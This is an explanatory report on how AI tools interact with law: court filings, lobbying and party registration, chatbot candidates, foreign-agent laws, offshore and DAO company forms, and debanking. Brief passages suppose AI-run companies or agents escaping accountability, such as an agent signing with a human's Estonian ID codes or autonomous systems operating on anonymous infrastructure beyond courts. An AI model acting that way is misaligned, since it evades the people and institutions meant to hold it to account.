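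Judges have less freedom to use AI for their own rulings. Shah and Levy say that current guidance bars federal judges from using it to draft opinions. Caution is reasonable, since two federal judges admitted in 2025 that their staff had used AI to prepare rulings with serious errors. But if plaintiffs write faster and judges do not, the number of unresolved cases will eventually grow. So far, cases filed by people without lawyers are taking about as long as they did before the pandemic.

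### Small plaintiffs or large ones?

The large number of new people suing is the best evidence that cheap filing helps small parties. Zhang and colleagues also found that the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours barely grew. This suggests that wealthy clients are still willing to pay more for lawyers, but it does not show that they are winning more often.

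Debt collection is a stronger reason to think that well-funded parties could gain more. Collectors sue in bulk, and many defendants never respond. Suppose a collector spends $200 on court costs and $200 on preparing each case, wins 80 percent of its cases and collects half of what it wins. It recovers an average of 40 cents per dollar of debt, so it breaks even on a debt of $1,000. If AI cuts the preparation cost to $20, the break-even point falls to $550, and it becomes profitable to sue people who owe between $550 and $1,000.

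AI could also help those people defend themselves. If more of them responded and the collector won only 40 percent of its cases, the collector would break even at $1,100, even with the cheaper preparation. Even an imperfect chatbot might get them to respond. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* includes a similar argument, that policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with the help people would otherwise get.

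There is little sign in federal court that more defendants are using AI to represent themselves. The number of self-represented defendants fell from an average of 4,650 a year before 2023 to 3,896 in 2025. Most debt cases are in state courts, where defendants may be using AI more. But a debt collector can decide once to automate thousands of lawsuits, while each defendant has to open the letter, understand the deadline and decide to respond.

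## Who must register to take part in politics and advocacy?

The health charity cannot sue a drug company just because it objects to high prices, but it can campaign for a law to lower them. In most democracies, people may speak, write and meet for this purpose without registering. Registration rules apply when a group collects tax-deductible gifts, pays people to lobby, supports candidates or, in some countries, takes money from abroad.

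### From a petition to a party

Suppose the three founders begin with a website and a petition. In the United States, they can work as an unincorporated association without notifying any official. If they want donations to be tax-deductible, they normally have to apply to the IRS once the charity takes in more than $5,000 a year. The charity may do limited lobbying, but it may not support or oppose a candidate.

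An organisation must register under the US federal lobbying law if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and employs a lobbyist. An employee counts as a lobbyist after contacting officials more than once and spending at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months. Because the test measures human time, an employee whose AI agents do the research and draft the letters could contact far more officials and still stay below 20 percent, so the organisation might never have to register. It would be more likely to have to register in Germany, where one test requires registration after more than 30 contacts in three months. It would not have to register in Britain, where the register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and senior officials for clients.

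The founders would need a separate organisation to back candidates. A group whose main purpose is to influence federal elections becomes a political committee once it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year. It must then name a treasurer and publish its accounts.

Countries differ most in what they require of a new party. The British figures below come from Central FM, a radio station, and the New Zealand figures come from the Electoral Commission's *Party Registration Handbook*.

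| Place | Main requirements | How many humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £150 and a plan for obeying the finance rules | At least two officers |
| New Zealand | NZ$500 and an auditor | More than 500 paying members who are eligible to enrol as voters |
| Germany | Signatures in each state where the party wants to put up a list of candidates | At least three on the executive, plus up to 2,000 signatories per state |
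| Texas | Proof of support, from party meetings or a petition | About 81,000 supporters in 2024 |

Britain's rules are the easiest for a tiny group to meet. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires a party to have a leader, a treasurer and a nominating officer, who handles the party's lists of candidates. One person can hold all three posts if the application also gives the name and home address of another officer. Two people who did whatever an AI system recommended could therefore register a party.

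They would find it much harder to contest a general election. Each parliamentary candidate needs ten local signatures and a £500 deposit, which the candidate gets back only by winning more than 5 percent of the vote. Nobody can stand in two constituencies at once, so to fight all 632 seats in Great Britain, the party would need 632 people willing to stand, 6,320 signatures and £316,000 in deposits.

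### Why a campaign needs a treasurer

An AI agent can draft a party's constitution, fill in the forms, check each donation against the legal limit and prepare the accounts. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign-finance law, lets staff, volunteers or consultants do the treasurer's work, but the treasurer remains responsible for it. The same would presumably be true if software did the work.

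The FEC's *Appointing a treasurer* explains that a committee cannot raise or spend money without a treasurer. If the treasurer resigns, the committee must stop doing both until it names another. In Britain, by contrast, the party leader normally takes over the treasurer's duties automatically until the party registers a replacement.

The FEC's *Compliance procedures* explains why the agency insists on a "live person". Political committees can act only through people, and many exist for a single election, so that person may be the only one left to deal with by the time investigators arrive.

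Treasurers are personally liable if they knowingly and wilfully break the law, or if they intentionally keep themselves ignorant of the facts. This partly solves the problem of Rosa, the paid director who might escape prosecution because her company's AI system gave her very little information, since a treasurer who chose not to look at what the software was doing would have a weaker excuse. A treasurer who looked but did not understand it might still have a good excuse.

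Software would also struggle to donate in its own name. American committees must report the name, address and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, and it is illegal to donate in another person's name. Software could avoid this problem by donating through a company. American companies can fund super PACs, which spend independently of candidates, and British parties can accept money from companies that do business in Britain. If software ran such a company, the accounts would show the company's name but not how it had decided to give.

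### Chatbots on the ballot

In 2024 Victor Miller tried to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on behalf of VIC ("Virtual Integrated Citizen"), a chatbot he had built with ChatGPT. He planned to let VIC make the decisions and to attend ceremonies himself as its "meat avatar". Only a "qualified elector" can run for office in Wyoming, and Secretary of State Chuck Gray told Fortune (2024) that this "necessitates being a real person". VIC's name was on the candidate list at first, but the Laramie County Clerk (2024) announced that the candidate was Miller, a registered voter, and that his name would appear on the ballot. He won 327 of 11,036 votes, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*.

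Miller applied again in 2026, this time to run for the US Senate as just "Victor". Gray's office asked him to resubmit the form so that it followed the state's rules on ballot names, and to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not an AI bot. He did not do so, and on May 29 a federal judge refused to order the state to accept him, finding that he was unlikely to win his case (Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026)). Miller then amended his complaint, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). He argues that people know him as "Victor" and that no other candidate had to confirm being a person.

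The formal ground for rejecting Miller was his name, although Gray presented the outcome as a victory over AI candidates. That ground would not stop a human from running under a full name and promising to obey a chatbot. Miller's nephew Landon did much the same and got onto the candidate list for Cheyenne's city council, as McFarland (2026) reports in *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*.

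British officials were more relaxed about names. Steve Endacott, who chairs the AI company Neural Voice, stood for Parliament in Brighton in 2024 as the human behind "AI Steve". Candidates had to be adults and, broadly, British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens, and Endacott qualified. Euronews (2024) reported that he would attend Parliament in person and vote according to feedback collected by his platform. He stood as an independent because the registration of his party, SmarterUK, was delayed (Travolution's *Steve Endacott creates avatar ‘AI Steve’ to stand in general election*). UK Parliament records 179 votes for "Steve AI", about 0.3 percent of the total and the fewest of the eight candidates, so he lost his deposit.

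Both men also depended on OpenAI's software. Lau and Asada report in *AI have a dream?* that the company cut off their access because of the campaigns. A company's terms of service can be a more immediate obstacle for an AI candidate than election law.

Lau and Asada also describe Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that won none of the more than 50 seats it contested in 2025. Its founder resigned, and Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to replace him. Okumura then announced that an AI system with a penguin avatar would lead the party and that he would be its assistant. He remained the party's legal representative because Japanese law requires a natural person in that role, and the AI could not stand for election because candidates must be Japanese citizens. According to TRT World, the AI would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources but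 would not direct its members' political activities. At the time of the announcement, the party had not chosen a system or set a date.

All three arrangements depend on a human keeping a promise. A mayor who had promised to follow VIC could ignore it on the first day, and neither VIC nor the voters could enforce the promise in court.

### Albania's minister for AI

Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's website, would become a minister and make public contracts free of corruption. But DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The government's own list gives Rama responsibility for Diella's "establishment and functioning".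 DW found no evidence that the chatbot made any decisions.

Thirty-nine opposition legislators asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those parts of the decrees, but the court rejected their request by a majority on October 8, 2026. According to the court's announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The legislators lost partly because the court can review the appointment of an office-holder, and it found no office-holder in this case. They had also chosen grounds that did not fit the decrees or that they had no right to use.

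The decrees therefore remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026), but they give Diella no power of its own. If officials start following its recommendations on contracts, Rama and those officials will still have to answer for the results. The actor Anila Bisha has sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, and the defendants include Rama, the Council of Ministers and the state's information agency, according to Tirana Times.

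### How foreign-agent laws work

The United States passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, mainly in response to Nazi propaganda. It works roughly like this:

1. Somebody in the United States agrees to act at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or individual. Foreign money without any direction is not normally enough.
2. The work involves politics, publicity, fundraising or dealing with American officials, and no exemption applies. Diplomats, ordinary traders and many academics are exempt.
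3. Within ten days, the agent registers with the Justice Department, which publishes the details.
4. The agent labels the material it distributes for the foreign client, and reports its activities and finances every six months.

Around 500 agents are registered under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act at any time. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison, but the Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. It became more active after 2017, then announced in February 2025 that it would limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Nick Robinson, a lawyer who studies rules on non-profits, warned in 2020 that the Act's wording is broad enough to cover many ordinary charities, since acting at a foreign partner's "request" can be enough to require registration. American groups are therefore protected more by light enforcement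 than by the wording of the Act.

Russia's government cited the American law when it passed its own in 2012, and has extended it repeatedly:

- The 2012 law required organisations to call themselves "foreign agents" if they took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. Almost none volunteered, so in 2014 the Justice Ministry gained the power to add them itself.
- Legislators extended the label to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals from 2019.
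- Since December 2022 the ministry has not had to show foreign funding at all. "Foreign influence" is enough.
- In 2024 foreign agents lost the right to stand for election, and businesses could no longer advertise with them.
- In October 2025 a single earlier fine became enough to expose someone to prosecution for breaking the rules again.

By mid-2025 Russia's justice ministry had listed more than 1,000 people and organisations as foreign agents. They must label everything they publish, including social media posts. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, Russia's best-known human rights organisation, largely because it had failed to label its material. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that the law had violated the rights of 73 organisations, but Russia no longer accepts the court's judgments.

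Georgia's government withdrew a similar bill after protests in 2023 and passed it the next year. Organisations with more than 20 percent of their income from abroad had to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" or face a fine of 25,000 lari, about $9,000. By the September 2024 deadline, 476 had applied, but many leading groups refused. In 2025 the government added a close copy of FARA, with prison sentences of up to five years, and separately began requiring its approval for foreign grants. The grant rule may matter more, because an organisation that registers can still lose its funding.

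India relies more on permission than on labels. An organisation needs a licence from the Home Ministry to receive foreign donations, and normally qualifies only after working for three years and spending 1.5 million rupees (about $17,000). A newer group must apply for approval of a specific donor and project. Since 2020, foreign donations have had to arrive through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, and recipients may not pass them on to other groups. Political parties and candidates cannot take foreign donations.

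The ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 of these licences, and roughly 16,000 remain active. Many of the cancelled licences belonged to dormant groups that had stopped filing accounts, so the total overstates how many groups the government singled out. But the ministry has wide discretion. In December 2021 it refused to renew the licence of Mother Teresa's Missionaries of Charity, citing unspecified "adverse inputs", then restored it within two weeks.

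AI can do much of the paperwork these laws require, including the labels and the six-monthly reports. But it can't persuade a frightened landlord or advertiser to deal with a listed organisation, or get permission from a ministry that doesn't want to give it.

### What happens to civil society

Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash (2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding for non-governmental organisations between 1993 and 2012. Governments were more likely to do so after competitive elections, which suggests they feared organisations that might help their opponents.

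The same researchers studied Ethiopia, which in 2009 barred groups with more than 10 percent foreign funding from working on human rights. Most local human rights groups closed or switched to other work, while many development charities survived by changing how they described what they did. An outright funding limit is harsher than a register, so Ethiopia's case is better evidence about India and about Georgia's grant rule than about FARA.

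Dupuy and Prakash (2018) found that aid from foreign governments fell by about 32 percent after countries adopted laws restricting charities. Governments that pass such laws often become more repressive in other ways, which could explain part of the fall.

### Who pays and who speaks

Voters can judge a campaign better if they know who is funding it, and it is already easy to fake public support. In 2017 the US government invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, and a 19-year-old student used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. Many of the fakes used identical or near-identical text, which helped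 investigators find them, but a modern AI system could make every one different.

The strongest argument for counting humans is that it helps show how much support a party has. The 500 members New Zealand requires are harder to fake than 500 supporters on a website, because they must pay and be eligible to enrol as voters. Britain requires only two officers, which is almost no evidence of a party's support.

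Disclosure can also endanger people. In 1956 Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and faced violence when their names became known. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the organisation could keep the list secret. But it has upheld mandatory disclosure of campaign donors, partly because an unpopular group can seek an exemption if its supporters face threats.

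Official discretion is the more serious danger, because nobody can be sure of avoiding "foreign influence" when a minister decides what it means. By contrast, an American committee can work out whether it has spent $1,000, and a British party knows whether it has a treasurer. Rules based on measurable acts, with an appeal to an independent court, give governments fewer ways to exclude their opponents.

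AI makes it easier to avoid some of the measurable acts that trigger registration. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies to agents inside the United States, because foreign governments used to need local people to write in fluent English, run publications and reply to readers. A government that uses AI to do this work from its own territory may have no agent in the United States who has to register.

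## Can a group avoid these rules by choosing another jurisdiction?

A group can change the law that governs its company without moving anyone. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever it does business.

In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla moved its registration from Delaware to Texas, where it already had its headquarters. Texas later allowed public companies to stop shareholders with less than 3 percent of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted that limit. The move changed who could sue Tesla's directors, but not the safety rules for its cars or the taxes on its factories. Delaware legislators responded with a bill to discourage other companies from leaving, according to Invezz's *Elon Musk’s $100B Tesla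 pay battle* (2025).

### How one place can supply companies to others

Bayern argues that if one jurisdiction allows companies run by software, they can probably operate in others too, and that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent this. The model statute behind many American LLC laws partly supports him. A state that follows it cannot refuse to register an outside LLC merely because the LLC's home law differs from its own. But the statute also bars outside LLCs from exercising any power that local LLCs lack, and a hostile court could use that provision against companies run by software.

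The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Centros* (1999). A Danish couple had formed an English company with £100 of capital to avoid Denmark's minimum of 200,000 kroner, although they planned to trade only in Denmark. The court ruled that Denmark had to register the company's branch anyway. Tens of thousands of German businesses later became English companies, and in 2008 Germany responded by creating a company form that needs only one euro of capital.

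Recognition can also end. After Brexit, German courts no longer had to treat English companies run from Germany as companies. In 2021 a Munich court held that such a business counted as a partnership or a sole trader, which makes its owners personally liable for its debts.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill on AI-run companies (AICs) would apply Delaware law to an AIC's internal affairs, to its contracts unless they provided otherwise, and to its liability for injuries unless the usual principles for choosing between laws required another law. Injury cases would often fall under that last exception. For example, if an AIC's delivery robot hit a pedestrian in Ohio, an Ohio court would normally apply Ohio law.

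### What moving the company does not change

A company that opens an office or hires staff in another state usually has to register there and appoint a registered agent. If it doesn't, the state can fine it and refuse to hear its lawsuits. Local licensing laws and taxes also apply.

The three founders of the health charity would therefore gain little by forming it abroad. Illinois would still forbid it to offer AI therapy to people in Illinois. Its American donors would generally lose their tax deduction, because the deduction covers only gifts to organisations formed in the United States. A bank would have more documents to check and a stronger reason to refuse it an account.

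### Estonia's digital residents

Estonia makes it unusually easy to run a company from abroad. Since 2014 it has offered foreigners e-residency, a digital identity issued by the government. Holders can sign documents and form and manage an Estonian company online, according to Baltic News' *E-residents have established over 30,000 companies in Estonia*. They gain no right to live in the country. Other EU members must recognise these companies.

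Estonia's government e-Residency programme had more than 144,000 holders and 44,000 companies in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025* (2026) reports that the state's direct revenue from them rose by 87 percent in 2025. Estonian World's *Estonia’s e-residency posts record revenues* cautions that much of the gain is concentrated and partly due to timing.

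E-residency is a poor way to hide one's identity. Applicants submit a government photo ID and a statement of their reasons, and pay €100 to €120, according to e-Estonia's *Factsheet e-Residency* (2026). The police check their backgrounds, and applicants give fingerprints and collect the identity card in person. e-Residency's managing director, Liina Vahtras, calls the slow process around the plastic card the biggest obstacle to growth. Estonia plans to check faces remotely instead, which would be more convenient but expose the programme to the faked video that already troubles banks.

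An AI agent could run an Estonian company if the holder of a digital ID card gave it the card's codes. This would break the rules on using the card, and a court would probably start by treating anything the agent signed as the holder's own act.

The card does not entitle anyone to a bank account. Estonian banks usually want evidence of a real connection to the country, such as local customers or staff, and may want to meet the owner. They have reason to be careful, because about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, between 2007 and 2015. Many e-residents use online payment firms elsewhere in Europe, which do their own identity checks.

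The country where the owner lives can also tax the company. Estonia taxes company profits only when the company pays them out. But if a designer runs her Estonian company from a flat in Lyon, France may treat it as a business managed in France and tax its profits every year.

### Offshore companies for code

Cayman Islands law comes closer to allowing the company without members that Bayern describes. Since 2017, a Cayman foundation company has been able to continue after its last member leaves, and many DAOs use one to sign contracts or hold trademarks. But someone must still be responsible for running it. The company needs a director, and a secretary who is licensed to provide company services. Once it has no members, it also needs a supervisor who can hold the director to account.

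The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, has long registered companies for shipowners. Companies representing more than 20 percent of the world's shipping capacity are incorporated there, according to Mondaq's *Exploring the Marshall Islands DAO LLC*. Its *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* lets a DAO register as an "algorithmically managed" company, in which smart contracts replace managers. The founders don't need a local office, and registration takes at most 30 days, according to CoinDesk's *Marshall Islands Further Strengthen's Law That Made DAOs Legal Entities* (2023).

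Such a company must still have at least one member and use the firm MIDAO as its registered agent. It must also give the registrar the name, address, passport number and relevant cryptocurrency wallets of anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the ownership or votes. If nobody holds that much, it must identify whoever has "actual, effective, or sufficient responsibility or control".

A DAO with 1,000 small token holders can therefore keep nearly all of them anonymous if someone in charge shows a passport. An AI system with no human in charge could not truthfully name anyone, and it would have the same problem with the IRS or an American bank.

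Banks are another obstacle. ArxSetup's *Marshall Islands DAO LLC* offers these companies for $12,000 in the first year, but warns that only crypto-friendly institutions are likely to accept them. ArxSetup has little reason to exaggerate this problem, since it sells the companies.

The Bahamas adopted a stricter law, the *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026*, in March 2026. It requires a registered DAO to appoint at least one "responsible person" who answers for what the DAO does. That person must be an adult resident of the Bahamas or a company registered there, and a company must name a human to act for it. If the responsible person leaves, the DAO can vote only on a replacement, and after ten business days the regulator can appoint one.

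The Bahamian responsible person has more power than Rosa, the paid director who does whatever an AI system recommends. The responsible person can reject a vote that would commit the DAO to an unlawful contract. If they ignore a valid vote, the regulator can hold them personally liable. The Act also makes it harder for a group to try several jurisdictions, because an applicant must declare that it isn't registered as a DAO anywhere else and won't seek to be.

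### Próspera and the limits of a private city

A charter city is a district within a country that has its own rules on matters such as business, tax and courts. Honduras amended its constitution in 2013 to allow such districts, known as ZEDEs, after its Supreme Court struck down an earlier version. The best known is Próspera, on the island of Roatán. The American businessman Erick Brimen and his partners began it in 2017 through a Delaware company. Próspera's charter provided for tax incentives, its own police and an arbitration service, according to the *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors.

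Companies in Próspera can also choose their own regulations, as the zone's opponents at Liberation News complain. A business in a regulated industry can adopt the rules of an approved foreign country or propose its own for the zone's approval. Minicircle used this freedom to offer a gene therapy that American regulators had not approved. The treatment cost about $25,000, and patients had to fly to Roatán for it. An AI doctor approved by Próspera would have the same limitation, because Illinois law, for example, would still protect a patient at home in Illinois.

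The zone's legal position weakened once national politicians turned against it. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, soon after Xiomara Castro became president. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared that the whole framework had been unconstitutional from the beginning. The vote was 8–7, according to Colindres's *A Letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary*. The municipality forcibly closed one of Próspera's office buildings that October, as Pirate Wires' *What Happens When Your City is Deemed Illegal?* reports.

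Próspera stayed open, and Próspera ZEDE's *Honduran Supreme Court’s ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families* (2024) argues that Honduran law guarantees it 50 years of legal stability. But its 2021 stability agreement lasts only until 2064 or until ten years after any repeal, whichever comes first, which would mean April 2032. The 50-year claim therefore needs another legal basis, and the agreement refers to guarantees in an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait. Honduras denies that the agreement binds it.

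In June 2026, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described the project as still consolidating its hold on Roatán. Three months later, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) called the zones "legally void". Both can be accurate, because a business can keep operating without a secure legal basis until somebody enforces the ruling against it. But a bank or an insurer would have good reason to avoid such a business.

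The investors' best hope is arbitration outside the country. In December 2022, two Delaware companies and one from Texas brought a claim against Honduras at ICSID under a trade agreement with the United States. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts the claim at $10.8 billion, nearly a third of the country's annual output. That figure appears to be out of date, because Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reports that the companies now seek $1.6 billion.

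The tribunal has rejected Honduras's argument that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts first. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), it also refused to consider six further objections before the main case, including one that Próspera was never lawfully established. Honduras left ICSID in 2024 but rejoined on August 16, 2026, under a new president, Nasry Asfura, according to *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026).

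If the companies win, they will probably receive money rather than a restored zone, and the small businesses that moved to Próspera are not parties to the case. The investors needed ordinary American companies to bring the case, so an AI system that had invested in Próspera without a company could not have made a claim.

### How larger countries push back

Small jurisdictions depend on banks and customers elsewhere, which gives larger countries several ways to influence their laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) keeps two lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering and reviews them three times a year. It asks its members to take special precautions against countries on the blacklist, which has included North Korea and Iran. The grey list covers countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under supervision. In a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF),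 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its annual output.

The Cayman Islands were on the grey list from February 2021 to October 2023. To get off it, Cayman had to show, among other things, that it punished companies for failing to file accurate information about their owners.

The EU keeps a separate blacklist for tax, and has used it to press other jurisdictions to adopt economic-substance rules. These require companies in certain businesses, such as shipping, finance and intellectual property, to have enough staff, spending and premises in the place where they claim to earn their profits. Cayman, the British Virgin Islands and several other jurisdictions passed such rules in late 2018 to stay off the list.

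The Marshall Islands, which sells company registrations, shows how this pressure works. The EU blacklisted it in March 2019 and removed it that October, after it had reformed its rules. In February 2023 the EU blacklisted it again for not enforcing those rules properly, then removed it eight months later, after enforcement had improved. The country kept its registration business but had to accept terms set partly by others.

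Economic-substance rules could be particularly hard for AI-run companies to meet, because compliance depends on having enough employees and office space. A company that earns royalties from software might have neither. But the rules cover only listed activities and usually exempt companies that pay tax elsewhere, so many small AI businesses would not have to meet them.

Banks can put pressure on a country without any official list. A bank in a small country needs an account at a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent, to send and receive dollars. In 2018 the Marshall Islands passed a law to issue its own cryptocurrency as legal tender. The IMF urged it to reconsider, warning that the only domestic commercial bank could lose its last American correspondent. The currency did not launch on schedule. Losing that correspondent would have hurt families that received money from relatives in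 the United States, so a small country has much to lose by attracting a few risky companies.

These methods work less well against the United States. The FATF can criticise its rules, but few foreign banks can give up dealing in dollars.

### Would AI companies really move offshore?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous companies will move offshore and onto anonymous systems "beyond the reach of any court" if the United States offers them no accountable home. The prediction about moving offshore is weaker than the one about anonymous systems, because the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas both ask who is behind a DAO, while Delaware does not ask who owns an ordinary LLC. An owner who wanted to run an AI business without appearing on a register would therefore have more reason to stay in the United States than to leave.

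American courts can generally still hear claims against a company that moves abroad if the claims concern business it does in their state. However, a customer who wins may struggle to collect if the company keeps its money abroad.

Uniswap's token holders adopted a Wyoming legal form in 2025, which is the best evidence for Delaware's argument. A suitable domestic legal form can attract a group that wants to sign contracts and settle its taxes. It would do little to attract an AI system that holds cryptocurrency, rents servers and has no use for a company, and that kind of system is the most likely to end up on anonymous infrastructure.

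Delaware's draft bill would also let the committee that runs the trial make agreements with foreign regulators, so that AICs could operate abroad and foreign entities could join the trial in Delaware. Such an agreement would be only as strict as the weaker partner's checks, unless the committee insisted on its own.

Groups seem more likely to avoid these rules by choosing another American state than by moving to a Pacific jurisdiction. If the AIC succeeds, another state could copy it with a lower capital requirement and no committee, and the internal affairs rule would let owners choose that version while still doing business in Delaware.

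## Can governments use these requirements against lawful groups?

A government can use its power to freeze money launderers' accounts against protest movements too. Lawful groups are often easier to stop than a network like Russia's A7, because they use their own names and rarely have backup companies. If the health charity lost its only account, it could not collect donations or pay its staff, no matter how much of the work its AI agents did.

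Governments sometimes use a legal order to freeze a group's money or dissolve the group. The order can take effect overnight, but the group knows who issued it and can usually ask a court to review it. Officials can also pressure a bank or payment firm, which then drops the group as if by its own choice. The group may then have no official decision to challenge.

### Canada's nine-day freeze

In early 2022, truckers and other opponents of Canada's COVID-19 rules blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings. Some of this was already illegal, but many people took part peacefully. On February 14 the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988. An order the next day required banks to stop serving anyone involved "directly or indirectly" in the banned protests and to report their property to the police or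 the intelligence service. Banks could freeze accounts without a judge's approval.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* (2022) reports that at least 257 accounts were frozen, holding about C$7.8 million. According to the Parliament of Canada, officials later put the amount at C$8 million, almost half of it at one payment company. Police supplied some names, and banks could find others with their own software.

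Banks did not have to tell customers about a freeze, and nobody could sue a bank that had complied in good faith. A protester's spouse could lose access to a joint account. The finance department and the bankers' association both said they knew of no account frozen by mistake. This is only weak reassurance, because the association also said that banks found it very hard to dispute what the police told them.

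Banks began releasing accounts on February 21, and the order ended two days later. The argument over it has lasted far longer:

- **February 2023.** Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the emergency declaration and the freezes were "appropriate", as The Post Millennial reported.
- **January 2024.** A federal judge disagreed, ruling that the declaration was unlawful and the freezes were an unreasonable seizure, according to JURIST (2024).
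- **January 2026.** The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) dismissed the government's appeal. It objected in particular that banks had to disclose customers' property without a warrant or clear procedures.
- **October 2026.** The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, agreed to hear the case. Some filings are not due until May 2027.

The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The protesters have won in court so far, and the rulings may restrain the next government, but they came too late to help anyone who couldn't pay the rent that February.

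### How Russia closed Navalny's foundation

Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation investigated Russian officials and was the centre of the country's opposition. In August 2019 the authorities opened a money-laundering case against it, and a court froze more than 100 accounts linked to the foundation and its staff. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the foundation "extremist" and ordered its closure.

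The foundation rebuilt itself abroad and raised money through an American card processor. Russian investigators found donors in bank records, and courts have since convicted dozens of them. The foundation also accepted Bitcoin, which no Russian bank could freeze, but Bitcoin did not let it rent an office or employ people openly in Moscow.

Each step in Navalny's case had an ordinary legal form. Canada also has money-laundering laws and can dissolve organisations. The difference is that Canadian judges ruled against their government, which Russian judges almost never do in a case like his.

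### Pressure without an order

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that handled payments for fraudulent businesses. Payday lenders, who make small short-term loans at high interest, complained that banks were dropping lawful lenders too. The FDIC, one of the main bank regulators, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that put payday lenders and gun dealers alongside frauds. The lenders sued. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017, and in a 2019 settlement the FDIC acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies.

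This kind of pressure is hard to prove because a bank has little reason to reveal it. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent about two dozen letters asking banks to pause their cryptocurrency business. The public saw them only after Coinbase funded a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun lobby, had better evidence than most. It alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, met privately with the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 and offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's cut its ties with gun groups, according to The Regulatory Review. She then sent banks and insurers guidance letters that mentioned the "social backlash" against the NRA, according to the ABA Journal. Her lawyer denied that she had threatened anyone. Vullo also had a genuine case against the insurers, because some NRA policies covered losses that New York does not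 allow anyone to insure.

On May 30, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation (SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). The Court wrote that officials may not coerce private firms in order to "punish or suppress" views they dislike (opinion reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA*).

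The NRA still won no damages from Vullo, because in July 2025 an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The court cited the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and infringing the NRA's speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in February 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*). An official who did the same today would have a much weaker claim to immunity, so the case may help other groups more than it helped the NRA.

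### The fair banking order

President Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025) addresses what its supporters call debanking, where banks refuse or drop customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. It calls for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". But customers cannot enforce the order, because it creates no rights under its final section.

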